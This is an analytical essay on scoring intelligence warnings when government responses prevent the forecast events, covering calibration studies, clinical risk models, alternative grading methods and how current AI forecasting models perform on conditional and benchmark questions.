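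Friedman and Zeckhauser note in a footnote that analysts who issue strategic warnings have a reason to exaggerate so that policymakers will listen, and that policymakers may discount the warnings in response. They suggest that accuracy records would show how large this discount should be. But if the government acts on the warnings, the records will make honest analysts look like exaggerators, and policymakers will discount their warnings too much.

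### What forty warnings would show

Suppose a calibrated analyst issues 40 warnings, each giving a 70% chance of attack if the government does nothing. The government responds to half of them, and each response cuts the risk to 10%. About 14 attacks follow the 20 warnings that got no response, and about two follow the other 20. That makes about 16 attacks in 40 cases, or 40%, so the analyst looks overconfident by 30 percentage points. With 4,000 warnings there would be about 1,600 attacks, which is the same rate, and the larger sample would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion.

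Attacks followed 14 of the 20 unheeded warnings, which matches the analyst's 70% forecast. But scoring these warnings alone solves the problem only if the government's choice of which warnings to heed has nothing to do with how dangerous the situations were.

Governments have other sources of information, and they may respond to the warnings those sources support. Suppose the risk of attack without a response is 90% in 20 of the 40 cases and 50% in the other 20. The analyst can't tell the two groups apart and correctly gives the average risk of 70% for each case. The table shows the expected number of attacks for three ways of choosing which 20 warnings to act on.

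| Which warnings the government heeds | Attacks after 20 heeded warnings | Attacks after 20 unheeded warnings | Attack rate, all 40 | Attack rate, unheeded only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 2 | 14 | 40% | 70% |
| The 20 graver cases | 2 | 10 | 30% | 50% |
| The 20 milder cases | 2 | 18 | 50% | 90% |

The forecasts are identical in every row. If the government heeds the graver cases, the unheeded warnings make the analyst look overconfident by 20 points, but if it heeds the milder ones, perhaps because they are easier to deal with, the analyst looks underconfident by the same amount.

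An evaluator who can see what the government knew can partly correct for this. Suppose the files separate the 20 grave cases from the 20 milder ones, and the government responded to 15 of the grave cases and five of the milder ones. That leaves five grave and 15 milder cases among the unheeded warnings, with about 12 attacks between them, or 60%. The evaluator can instead calculate the attack rate for each type of unheeded case, which should be about 90% for grave cases and 50% for milder ones, and apply those rates to all 20 cases of each type. This gives the correct figure of 70%.

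However, the estimate for all 20 grave cases now depends on the five in which the government didn't act. If it had acted in every grave case, the evaluator would have had no cases on which to base the estimate. This is the problem of the untested branch again, and a larger archive won't solve it if the government always acts when the danger is greatest.

### Treating the distortion as a hypothesis

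Lehner and colleagues reply that people who raise the objection about feedback are interpreting the data before anyone has collected any. They treat the objection as a hypothesis and ask whether the effect exists and, if so, how large it is. They propose sorting forecasts into those that clearly affected events, those that may have and those that clearly didn't, then comparing the accuracy of the groups. They also suggest having independent raters assess each forecast's impact blind, so that a statistical adjustment can allow for it.

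Their own, simpler test used ten published products, most of which expressed probabilities in words. Reviewers read each forecast and estimated the probability it conveyed. Five reviewers gave figures between 70% and 85% for a statement that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. Subject experts who hadn't seen the forecasts or the reviewers' figures then judged whether each event had happened. One expert decided that the Iraq statement was definitely false and another couldn't answer.

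The experts could determine the outcomes of 144 forecasts. Of the 34 events that the reviewers' figures put at about 80%, 28 happened, or 82%. The match was poorer at other levels. Only seven of the 15 events at the 60% level happened, and the gap between forecast and frequency averaged about ten percentage points across all levels. Lehner and colleagues had expected analysts to be much less accurate than the analysts themselves believed, but concluded that the forecasts were reasonably calibrated. They saw "no hint" of an effect from warnings changing events.

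This is useful evidence that scoring is practical, but a weak test of policy feedback. Eight of the ten products were forecasts about Iran, Sudan and South Africa sold to subscribers by the private publishers STRATFOR and Jane's. Few governments are likely to have changed course because of them. The other two were the declassified main judgements of National Intelligence Estimates on Iraq and on terrorism. Lehner and colleagues found similar calibration in these two and the private products, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few documents. They didn't carry out the sorting by impact or the blind ratings.

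The sample is also too small to rule out a modest effect. With 28 events out of 34, the true frequency could plausibly be from about 66% to 92%. Suppose the analysts were right that the risk was 80% without a government response, and governments heeded a tenth of the forecasts and cut those risks to 10%. The expected frequency would be 73%, well within that range. If governments had heeded half the forecasts, it would have been 45%, which the data rule out. So on these assumptions the test is evidence against a very large effect, but there was no reason to expect one in this set of forecasts.

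A small effect of responses might be visible in the results. At six of the seven probability levels with enough forecasts to plot, events happened less often than forecast. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to mild overconfidence, and they may well be right, but responses that prevented some of the events would produce the same pattern. Some forecasts also predicted that a bad thing would *not* happen, like the one about outside actors in Iraq. A successful response makes such a forecast come true, so it can hide the effect of responses that made other forecasts fail.

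Lehner and colleagues argue that anyone who believes in a large effect must also believe that the good calibration was a coincidence. On this view, the analysts were much less accurate than they looked, and policy happened to move events into line with their forecasts. That would be a strange coincidence if the forecasts described what would happen without a response. But plain forecasts may already allow for the government's likely response, in which case they could be well calibrated even though policy changed events a great deal.

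### How to sort the forecasts

Sorting forecasts by their impact on events can create the effect it is meant to detect. In a hypothetical set of 100 forecasts at 70%, no government acted on any forecast, and 70 of the events happened. Raters who know the outcomes wrongly credit government policy with preventing half of the 30 events that didn't happen. Their "clear impact" group then contains 15 forecasts, none of which came true, while 70 of the other 85 (82%) did. The warnings appear to have had a powerful effect on events, although they had none.

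Hiding the forecasts' accuracy from raters wouldn't fully prevent this, because it is hard to judge whether a policy affected an event without knowing whether the event happened. It would be safer to ask raters what the government did and have them answer from documents dated before the outcome. They could record whether the ministry read the warning, whether it moved troops, and how many. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose a database in which analysts log each forecast, its probability and eventually its outcome. An agency that kept such a database could also log the government's response with little extra work.

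If a response is very effective, the comparison doesn't need many cases. In the example with random heeding, attacks follow 14 of 20 unheeded warnings and 2 of 20 heeded ones, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. If the response only cuts the risk of attack from 70% to 50%, the evaluator needs about 46 warnings in each group before the expected difference is twice its standard error.

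Riehle describes records that might allow a rough version of this. From 1955 into the 1960s, the CIA compiled quarterly lists of the National Intelligence Estimates that had contributed to US security policy. The lists overlapped with the validity studies, so a historian could check whether the listed estimates did worse than the others.

An estimate's presence on a list shows only that officials used it in writing a policy, not that the policy changed the outcome. One estimate listed in 1958 considered how other countries would react if the United States used nuclear weapons in limited wars in the Far East. The United States never did, so that forecast was never tested, however much officials relied on it.

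Low-probability warnings are harder to study in this way. Lehner and colleagues point out that useful early warnings usually concern improbable events, and that an analyst who writes "a small chance" is well calibrated if most of those events don't happen. This protects the analyst's reputation but makes the effect of the government's response very hard to detect. Of 40 warnings at 10%, about four should come true if nobody responds. If the government heeds half of them and cuts those risks to 1%, about two should come true, a difference no evaluator could distinguish from luck.

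When events are rare, a forecaster can also build a good accuracy record by never issuing a warning. Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and supposedly said he had been wrong only twice.

### The Canadian forecasts

The largest studies of real intelligence forecasts come from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the government's strategic assessment unit. Between 2005 and 2011, the analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. If any probability above 50% counts as a prediction that the event would happen, 94% of the forecasts were right. The average Brier score was 0.074. The forecast probabilities typically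 differed from how often the events happened by about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were underconfident and gave probabilities too close to 50%.

These forecasts, unlike most of those that Lehner's group tested, went to senior officials who could act on them, but Mandel and Barnes didn't test whether the officials did. They come closest to the subject when they compare analysts with doctors and lawyers. If a doctor's patient recovers, they write, the patient is unlikely to question the doctor's forecast, because the treatment's success matters more. Analysts, by contrast, "do not make policy decisions or intervene directly". But the officials who read their reports can intervene, and the effect on the forecast is the same.

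Mandel and Barnes also left out conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the 3,881 judgements they collected. This was reasonable for a study of accuracy alone, since many of the conditions may never have been met. But it removed the forecasts most likely to state what would happen under different policies.

One of their results bears indirectly on feedback. Independent experts rated how important each forecast was for policy. The more important forecasts were underconfident by a median of about seven percentage points, compared with four for the less important ones. If governments acted most on important forecasts and regularly prevented events that analysts had called likely, those forecasts should have looked more overconfident. This is some evidence against a large effect on high-probability warnings. But important forecasts don't necessarily influence policy, and Canada could probably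 do little about most events in the Middle East and Africa.

The measure of underconfidence can also hide feedback. Suppose an analyst gives a 25% chance of a coup, and a response cuts the risk to 5%. Coups then follow only 5% of such warnings, which the measure counts as underconfidence because the analyst should apparently have been surer that no coup would happen. The expected Brier score also improves, from about 0.19 to 0.09. Policy feedback therefore makes an analyst look overconfident about probable events and underconfident about improbable ones. Averaging all the forecasts may hide both effects, so an evaluator has to compare heeded and unheeded warnings at each level of probability.

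Mandel and Barnes tested a way to correct underconfident forecasts by making them more extreme. Their conversion raises 75% to 90%, lowers 25% to 10% and turns 10% into zero. It cut the typical calibration error from about 13 points to less than five. They warn other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the conversion, and officials' responses to warnings are another reason for caution. If 10% warnings rarely came true because officials acted on them, the conversion would lower those warnings to zero. Officials might then stop taking precautions, and the danger would return.

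Later Canadian work supports the finding that the forecasts were accurate. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* covered 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 were clear enough to code, and found good calibration with some underconfidence. It found no support for the claim that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about ten years of this research and also reported high accuracy and significant underconfidence. They found that accuracy suffers substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of words like "likely". These results are strong evidence that intelligence forecasts can be scored, but they don't measure how much the readers' decisions changed the scores.

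### Clinical models that doctors act on

Hospitals face the same problem but keep better records. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argue that clinical risk models lose measured accuracy when clinicians act on them and prevent the predicted outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, whose later work is discussed above, add that some accuracy measures can rise instead, depending on which patients doctors treated before using the model.

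Suppose a model correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 30% risk of a dangerous complication if untreated. Doctors treat 800 of them, and the treatment halves the risk. About 120 treated patients and 60 untreated patients have the complication, which is 18% of the total. An auditor who compares 18% with 30% would wrongly conclude that the model exaggerates the risk.

The hospital might then retrain the model on its recent patients, so that the model predicts an 18% risk for similar patients. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they stop treating this group. The group's actual risk goes back to 30%, and 120 more of the next 1,000 patients have the complication. The retrained model fitted its data perfectly, but the data came from patients whom doctors were treating. An intelligence agency makes the same mistake if it marks its analysts' 70% warnings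 down to 40% because only 40% came true.

Medical evaluators can correct for this distortion using randomised trials, which governments usually lack. If a trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, the evaluator can double the 120 complications among treated patients to estimate how many there would have been without treatment. Adding the 60 among untreated patients gives 300 in 1,000, or 30%, so the model was right. The method works even if doctors chose to treat the sickest patients, provided the treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion.

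In principle an evaluator could apply this correction to the 40 warnings. In the example with random heeding, the response cuts the risk of attack to one-seventh, from 70% to 10%. Multiplying the two attacks after heeded warnings by seven gives 14, and adding the 14 attacks after unheeded warnings gives 28 attacks for 40 warnings, or 70%.

But no government has run a randomised trial of mobilisation, so the evaluator would have to guess the one-seventh. The correction is also very sensitive to luck when attacks are rare. There is about a 12% chance that no attacks follow the 20 heeded warnings. If that happened, the correction would put the no-response risk at about 35%. There is about a 13% chance of four or more attacks. With four, the correction would estimate that, without any response, 42 attacks would have followed the 40 warnings.

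## Judging an assessment by something other than the final outcome

When a government's response hides whether a warning was right, an evaluator can still check its facts, the quality of its reasoning, whether other forecasters agree, and whether it helped its readers. Each substitute misses something, and analysts can manipulate all of them.

### Splitting a warning into claims

A warning of an attack usually rests on smaller claims, most of which the government's response does not change. Suppose the analyst in the earlier border example sends a warning on 20 March, and the government decides how to respond on 5 April.

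| Claim | Stated probability | When an evaluator can check it | Can the response change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour has at least 40 battalions near the border today | 95% | Within days, from satellite images | No |
| Its president approved a plan of attack in February | 75% | Perhaps years later, from archives or defectors | No |
| It will move bridging equipment to the border river by 2 April | 80% | On 2 April, before the government decides | No, if the warning stays secret |
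| At least five more battalions will arrive in the next seven days (a forecast the analyst repeats every week) | 60% | A week after each forecast | Only slightly in so short a time |
| At least 500 of its soldiers will cross the border between 15 April and 30 June if the government does nothing | 70% | On 30 June, but only if the government does nothing | A response leaves it untested |

The evaluator can score the claims about battalions and bridging equipment by 5 April, whatever the government then decides. The claim about the president may take decades to check, but no mobilisation can make it false. Likewise, the American claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction concerned the present, and the invasion showed that it was already wrong when it was made.

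The claims that are easiest to check are often the least important. Riehle borrows Gregory Treverton's distinction between puzzles, such as the range of a missile, and mysteries, such as what a leader will decide. When the CIA reviewed its estimates in the 1950s, it found that its judgements about political decisions were more often wrong or impossible to check. In October 1994 any competent analyst could count the Iraqi troops near Kuwait, but it was hard to tell what Saddam Hussein meant to do with them. Scoring analysts on present facts, such as the number of troops, mostly tests how good their sources are.

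Early indicators can test the analyst's interpretation if an attacker and a bluffer would behave differently. Suppose a neighbour that plans to attack has an 80% chance of moving its bridging equipment by 2 April, and a bluffer has a 30% chance. An evaluator who starts with even odds and sees the equipment move should raise the probability of a real attack plan to about 73%. If a bluffer would move the equipment just as often, correctly predicting the move shows only that the analyst knows how armies conduct exercises.

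An evaluator can find indicators that separate two views by asking people who hold them. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), call this adversarial collaboration. Their example is a dispute between people who think China is expansionist and people who think it is defensive but easily provoked. Both sides can explain the same behaviour for years, so each must say in advance what evidence would lower its confidence, perhaps from 90% to 75%. A side that lowers its confidence that much is treating the evidence as three times as likely if the other side is right. Both sides can still make excuses afterwards, but a written commitment makes this more embarrassing.

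Short-horizon forecasts, such as the weekly one in the table and the Covid-19 forecasts of Bracher and colleagues, leave a new policy little time to change the outcome. An analyst can make them alongside a warning so that the evaluator has something to score, but they come too late to serve as warnings themselves.

Near-term forecasts mostly test whether analysts can see that things will continue as they are. *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), a US intelligence analyst's reflections on the job, says that these forecasts are the most accurate kind because governments and other complex systems have some inertia. Analysts do much worse at predicting sudden breaks. A panel that the CIA's director set up in 1983 found that the worst estimates came from forecasting a single outcome, with a "prejudice toward continuity".

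A short horizon can also make a serious disagreement very hard to detect. Suppose a worried analyst puts the risk of attack over the 11 weeks from 15 April to 30 June at 70%, and a calm colleague puts it at 20%. If the risk is the same every week, the worried analyst should forecast about a 10% chance of attack each week and the calm one about 2%. Even if the worried analyst is right, the two analysts' weekly Brier scores will differ by only about 0.007 on average. The evaluator would need about 210 weekly forecasts before that difference was twice its standard error. About 14 forecasts would be enough if each covered the whole period and the government never responded.

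Analysts who choose their own claims can fill an assessment with safe ones. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing the claims, or by giving credit only for beating a simple rule such as "next week will be like this week". Tetlock and Mellers report that experts struggle to beat simple extrapolation in stable periods.

### Grading the reasoning

Once analysts have written an assessment, a government's response can't change the reasoning in it. That makes the reasoning attractive to grade, and American intelligence agencies routinely do so. After the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and the Iraq weapons estimate, Congress passed a reform law in 2004 that led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The directive requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of politics and based on all available sources, and to follow nine "tradecraft standards". Under these, analysts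 should describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. The eighth standard is to make accurate judgements.

According to Riehle, an office under the Director of National Intelligence grades a random sample of reports from across the agencies each year. Two graders separately score each report on each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent), then discuss their scores and agree on one. A third grader reviews the result. The Defense Intelligence Agency has a similar system. Its graders come from outside the author's division, and it shares only combined results with its staff. The aim is to find out what training analysts need, and no analyst receives a personal score.

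The graders usually leave out accuracy because of the same difficulties that made the early validity studies fail. The office has assessed accuracy separately on request. In one report, it found that 87% of the intelligence community's judgements about the future "tested accurate", compared with about 56% for naval intelligence, but it classed 45% of all the judgements as unclear.

Grades are of little use if different graders give the same report different scores. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested how well graders agree, using 15 people with essay-marking experience who had completed or were studying for research degrees in the humanities. After two hours of training, the graders spent four days scoring 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly simplified version of the official scale. On a measure from 0 to 1, agreement on the total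 score was 0.37 for a single rater, which counts as poor. It rose to 0.50 for the average of two raters, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for all 15.

Marcoci and colleagues conclude that agencies need at least three raters per report, and they expect real problems to be harder to grade than the invented ones they used. Experienced intelligence officers might agree more closely than humanities graduates, though. The raters also worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the official graders gain by discussing their scores. Dropping the standard on charts and other visual information raised the agreement among three raters to 0.76, almost as much as adding three more raters did.

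Under the official scale's accuracy standard, graders classify judgements as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". Marcoci and colleagues converted these labels to marks of 0, 1 and 2. An analyst who writes "70% if we do nothing, 10% if we mobilise" would apparently get a lower mark than one who writes a plain 70%, even though the plain forecast is the one that a response can make wrong.

Graders can agree with each other and still reward the wrong things. Riehle cites critics who fear that tired graders will tick boxes, and others who think a standard checklist discourages creative analysis. The Cipher Brief warns that formal rules have increased the risk of over-correction and rigidity. Marcoci and colleagues did not test the more basic question of whether reports with high grades are more accurate.

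### Process or accuracy?

Tetlock and Mellers called the official faith in good process a "massive institutional bet". They wrote that the agencies had perhaps the world's largest collection of data for testing it. Managers already rated how well analysts followed the guidelines, and the agencies could compare those ratings with the accuracy of the analysts' later judgements. The ratings might be biased, because managers may think more highly of the reasoning of analysts they agree with.

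They also argue that agencies without accuracy scores get stuck in "accountability ping-pong". After a missed attack, critics demand more warnings, so the agency warns on weaker evidence and raises more false alarms. Critics then complain about the false alarms, so the agency demands stronger evidence and misses another attack. The agency changes which mistakes it makes but gets no better at telling dangerous situations from harmless ones. Accuracy scores could show whether a training course or a new standard improves that ability.

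Bobby W. defends a different idea of good analysis, borrowed from Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, who said that analysts are best at writing scouting reports on the opposing team, but policymakers want to know the final score. In this view, analysts should explain who the main actors are and what drives them, describe several ways events could unfold, and list signs that would show which one is coming. They should also tell policymakers how poorly anyone predicts sudden change. Bobby W. still wants analysts to give probabilities, but thinks much of their value comes from this other work.

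Self-negating warnings strengthen the analysts' case for being judged on process. Tetlock and Mellers raise the problem themselves, noting that the September 11 attacks would not have happened if an agency had had usable evidence of them. Yet they recommend accuracy scores partly because analysts who inflate threats to get attention would score badly. When a government acts on warnings, analysts who estimated the threat correctly score badly too. Tetlock and Mellers are still right that good process needs testing, since an agency could otherwise spend decades teaching habits that don't help.

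An agency could test its grades for reasoning by splitting warnings into separate claims and comparing the grades with the reports' accuracy on present facts and early indicators, which the government's response can't change. If well-graded reports were no more accurate on these than poorly graded ones, the agency would have good reason to doubt that the grades are much of a guide to its harder judgements.

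### Agreement with other forecasters

Neither approach scores the estimate that matters most, the risk of attack if the government does nothing. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring such estimates by comparing them with other people's. An organiser recruits forecasters with good records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and earns more the closer the prediction is.

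If a forecaster expects the other group to research the question honestly, they can't do better than to research it too and report the answer. But the method also has worse equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody gains by changing their own answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. They could all write zero without any research, or all write 100 million after a quick search. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does careful research, and that all careful researchers will reach the same answer, they have to do the research to win.

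The forecasters can also give separate answers for separate policies. Karger and colleagues ask them to imagine that the government adopts a policy immediately and everything else stays the same. Without this instruction, a forecaster might reason that a government would require masks only in a bad epidemic, and so predict more deaths with a mask requirement than without one. The secret source in the earlier mobilisation example caused the same confusion.

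In their main experiment, in June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned the participants to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In the first group, the prizes went to the forecasts closest to the real outcomes. In the second, they went to the forecasts closest to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In the third, the control group, they went to people drawn at random.

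Karger and colleagues measured each person's error against the control group's average. The median error was 0.53 standard deviations below that average for people scored on outcomes, 0.52 below for those scored on agreement and 0.34 below for the control group. Even the control group's median was below the average because a few very bad forecasts pulled the average up. The difference between the two scored groups was not statistically significant, but both did significantly better than the control group. On a second measure, which also covered how people expressed their uncertainty, people scored on outcomes did slightly but significantly better than those scored on agreement.

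The experiment shows that people rewarded for matching superforecasters' predictions forecast about as well as they would if rewarded for accuracy. However, the superforecasters were themselves competing to predict real outcomes. A panel estimating the risk of an attack that the government has already prevented has no real outcome to predict.

A second study came closer to this situation. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters each estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. According to the two teams' pooled forecasts, the best combination, which included a mask mandate and a three-week stay-at-home order, would save more than 40,000 lives.

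Later research supports some of the ranking. The forecasters expected a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people to have little effect, and a study of European regions also found that restrictions on large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters judged the stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders were effective. Karger and colleagues reply that the order in their question was stricter than most real American ones.

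Agreement is poor evidence when everyone makes the same mistake. The forecasters' pooled median for American deaths in 2020, assuming no sudden change of policy, was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. This may be a shared error, but it is a mild one, because they had given about a one-in-four chance of a number at least that high.

The scoring rule can make shared error worse. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of happening if the government does not respond, but both teams have read the same reassuring reports and settle on 40%. An analyst who correctly writes 70% gets a penalty of (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09, while everyone who writes 40% gets a perfect score. Two panels drawn from Israeli military intelligence in early October 1973 would probably have agreed that war was unlikely and scored well. Karger and colleagues justify the method with a formal model that excludes this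 problem by assuming that each forecaster's information is independent and unbiased.

Secrecy causes a related problem, because a forecaster who knows something the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. For a team of only three people cleared to see secret files, that chance would be 73%.

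In an anonymous survey after the policy study, 12 of 19 forecasters said that they had always reported exactly what they thought. The other seven said that they sometimes had not, though the difference averaged only about 15%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, nevertheless recommend the method for threats to humanity's survival, where waiting for the outcome is useless. It seems most useful for showing where independent teams disagree, since at least one of them must then be wrong.

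### Usefulness to the decision-maker

A warning can do good only if someone uses it, so agencies also try to measure their influence. Riehle reports that they attach feedback forms to their products, but few readers return them, and those who do tend to be the most or least satisfied. Officials who brief senior leaders in person pass on the leaders' questions and reactions. Defence intelligence officers also interview decision-makers every year. The decision-makers can sometimes name a report that helped them, but often speak only in general terms. In a 2015 survey of policymakers, only 15% of respondents had seen a report from naval intelligence.

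Even an analyst close to events may never learn what effect an analysis had. Riehle once sent one to a customer, and within days an operation took place that closely matched it. The customer gave no feedback, so Riehle never found out whether the analysis had influenced the operation.

Influence is also weak evidence that an assessment was right. In the earlier example, an attack would cost the country 100 units and mobilisation costs 15. A good analyst who persuades the government to mobilise cuts the risk of attack from 70% to 10%, and so cuts the expected loss, including mobilisation, from 70 units to 25. An equally persuasive alarmist, whose warning cuts the risk only from 5% to 1%, raises the expected loss from 5 units to 16. A survey of influence would rate both analysts equally highly, although one reduced the expected loss by 45 units and the other increased it by 11. To tell them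 apart, the evaluator would again need the no-response risk.

Leaders' satisfaction is an even worse guide, because they tend to welcome assessments that match what they already believe. Golda Meir thanked Aryeh Shalev for his reassurance three days before the Yom Kippur War. Officials largely ignored the accurate 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia, although Riehle thinks it would have scored well on most of today's tradecraft standards.

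Ikani, a scholar at Leiden University, avoids some of these problems by grading three parts of a warning separately, each on a five-level scale from full success to complete failure. The analytical grade measures whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process grade measures whether the warning reached the right people while they could still act, and the political grade measures whether those people took it seriously. Leaders who reject a warning on its merits can still earn a good political grade.

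| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain before and during Covid-19 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

Separate grades show what went wrong more clearly than a single verdict could. American agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic National Committee's computers. An FBI agent telephoned the committee, and the switchboard put the call through to a general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until about nine months and many more calls later. Better analysis would not have fixed this. In the Crimean case, warnings from the Polish and Swedish ministers reached the EU's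 foreign ministers, but many officials dismissed those two countries' ministers as hawks on Russia.

Ikani also points out that improving one grade can lower another. Analysts may simplify their findings to persuade a busy minister, or shorten their research so that the warning arrives sooner.

In all three cases the threat was real, and Ikani knew it when assigning grades. If a government responds and no attack comes, an evaluator can still judge from documents whether the warning arrived in time and whether leaders considered it properly. The analytical grade is much harder to give, because it depends on whether there was a threat to understand.

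### How analysts can game each substitute

The substitutes have different weaknesses, so an analyst who games one of them may still do badly on another.

| Substitute | What it measures | What it misses | How analysts can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present facts | Quality of sources and observation | What the adversary intends | Include many facts that are obviously true |
| Early indicators | Understanding of how an attack would develop | Whether the adversary would have gone through with it | Choose signs that would also appear in an exercise or a bluff |
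| Short-horizon forecasts | Skill at tracking current events | Sudden breaks and slowly growing dangers | Predict every week that little will change |
| Grades for reasoning | Clarity, sourcing and treatment of uncertainty | Whether the conclusion is true | Write to the checklist |
| Reciprocal scoring | Ability to predict what other careful forecasters think | Errors that everyone shares, and secrets that few people know | Report the conventional view, or collude with someone on the other team |
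| Influence and satisfaction | Whether leaders used or liked the assessment | Whether they should have | Tell leaders what they want to hear, or exaggerate to get their attention |
| Ikani's three grades | Where a warning succeeded or broke down | The analytical grade when a response may have prevented the event | Oversimplify the warning so that it travels faster and persuades more people |

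## Evaluating AI systems that advise governments

Evaluators can test an AI model on the same crisis a thousand times, with a different file each time, because the model keeps nothing between runs unless someone saves it. This makes it easy to run some tests that intelligence agencies could never run on their staff, since human analysts can't forget how a crisis ended and judge it afresh. But a government may take many of its warnings from a single model, and developers may train that model on what happened after its warnings.

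American intelligence agencies are adopting AI quickly. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports CIA Director John Ratcliffe's statement that the agency couldn't wait for a risk-free approach. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes similar changes at the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. *AI and expertise*, an article on the CIA's website by a counterintelligence analyst writing as Martin, describes intelligence as work that leaders delegate, consisting of observing the world and making sense of it. An analyst who gives part of this work to a model delegates it a second time, and the leader may not know which judgements came from the model. Agencies rarely publish what leaders did with a particular forecast, so outsiders can't tell how often a government has acted on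 a model's warning.

### How well current models forecast

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in the summer of 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. These questions often concern one-off events.

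Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the models are being compared with forecasts that people have not updated since. The institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable with time. But the forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with new human forecasts, and its results are similar. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. A year earlier the professionals had won by about 20 points.

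A model's accuracy also depends on what it reads. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved the results of four web search services for 150 prediction-market questions while the questions were still open, then gave four models the same saved results. All four forecast less accurately than the market. Where the gap was large, missing public information explained nearly three times as much of it as misreading did. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models.

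### Why the scores may not carry over

Typical questions in Metaculus's spring tournament were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A bot's answer has almost no effect on either. ForecastBench draws many of its questions from economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict, which a model's answers on the benchmark don't change either. Because the forecasts have so little effect on the outcomes, the Brier score works as intended. Scoring well on such questions is good evidence that a model can forecast events it doesn't influence, but its warnings can influence events when a government acts on them.

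Benchmark questions also tend to differ from the subjects of early warnings. Tao and colleagues used only questions due to close within 14 days, and dropped those that the market priced below 10% or above 90%. These limits suit a test that needs quick and uncertain results, but an early warning often concerns an unlikely event months away. Metaculus reminds its own bots in their instructions that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sound advice for questions about car deliveries, but a warning system given the same instructions would tend to miss the sudden changes that a government most wants to hear about.

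A government also needs to know how its own choices would change the risk, which is a conditional question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought models had probably improved since but still remained behind the best superforecasters.

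Simulated worlds allow a direct test, because an evaluator can save a game, play on from the same point with and without a single change, and observe both outcomes. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations trade, expand and fight. They switched one civilisation's government to a republic, or gave it 500 extra gold, and scored forecasts against the altered game. All nine models compared were more accurate when told about the change.

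*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test in the same game, and the results were worse. Eleven models had to predict how much each change would alter the civilisations' later fortunes. On the main measure, a perfect prediction scores 1 and a prediction of no effect scores 0. Every model scored below zero in the basic setting, and nine of the eleven were below −0.3. Most could predict the direction of an effect better than chance, but they often greatly overstated its size. GLM-5.3, the best model at forecasting ordinary quantities, was among the weaker ones at predicting directions.

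Overstating the effect of a response can lead a government to pay for one that isn't worth it. Suppose, as before, that an attack costs 100 units and mobilisation costs 15. Mobilising would cut the risk from 30% to 20%, which saves 10 units on average. If a model's estimate is a cut to 10% instead, the government expects to save 20 units and mobilises at an expected loss. The decision will look prudent unless such cases recur often enough to reveal that the risk after mobilisation is 20%.

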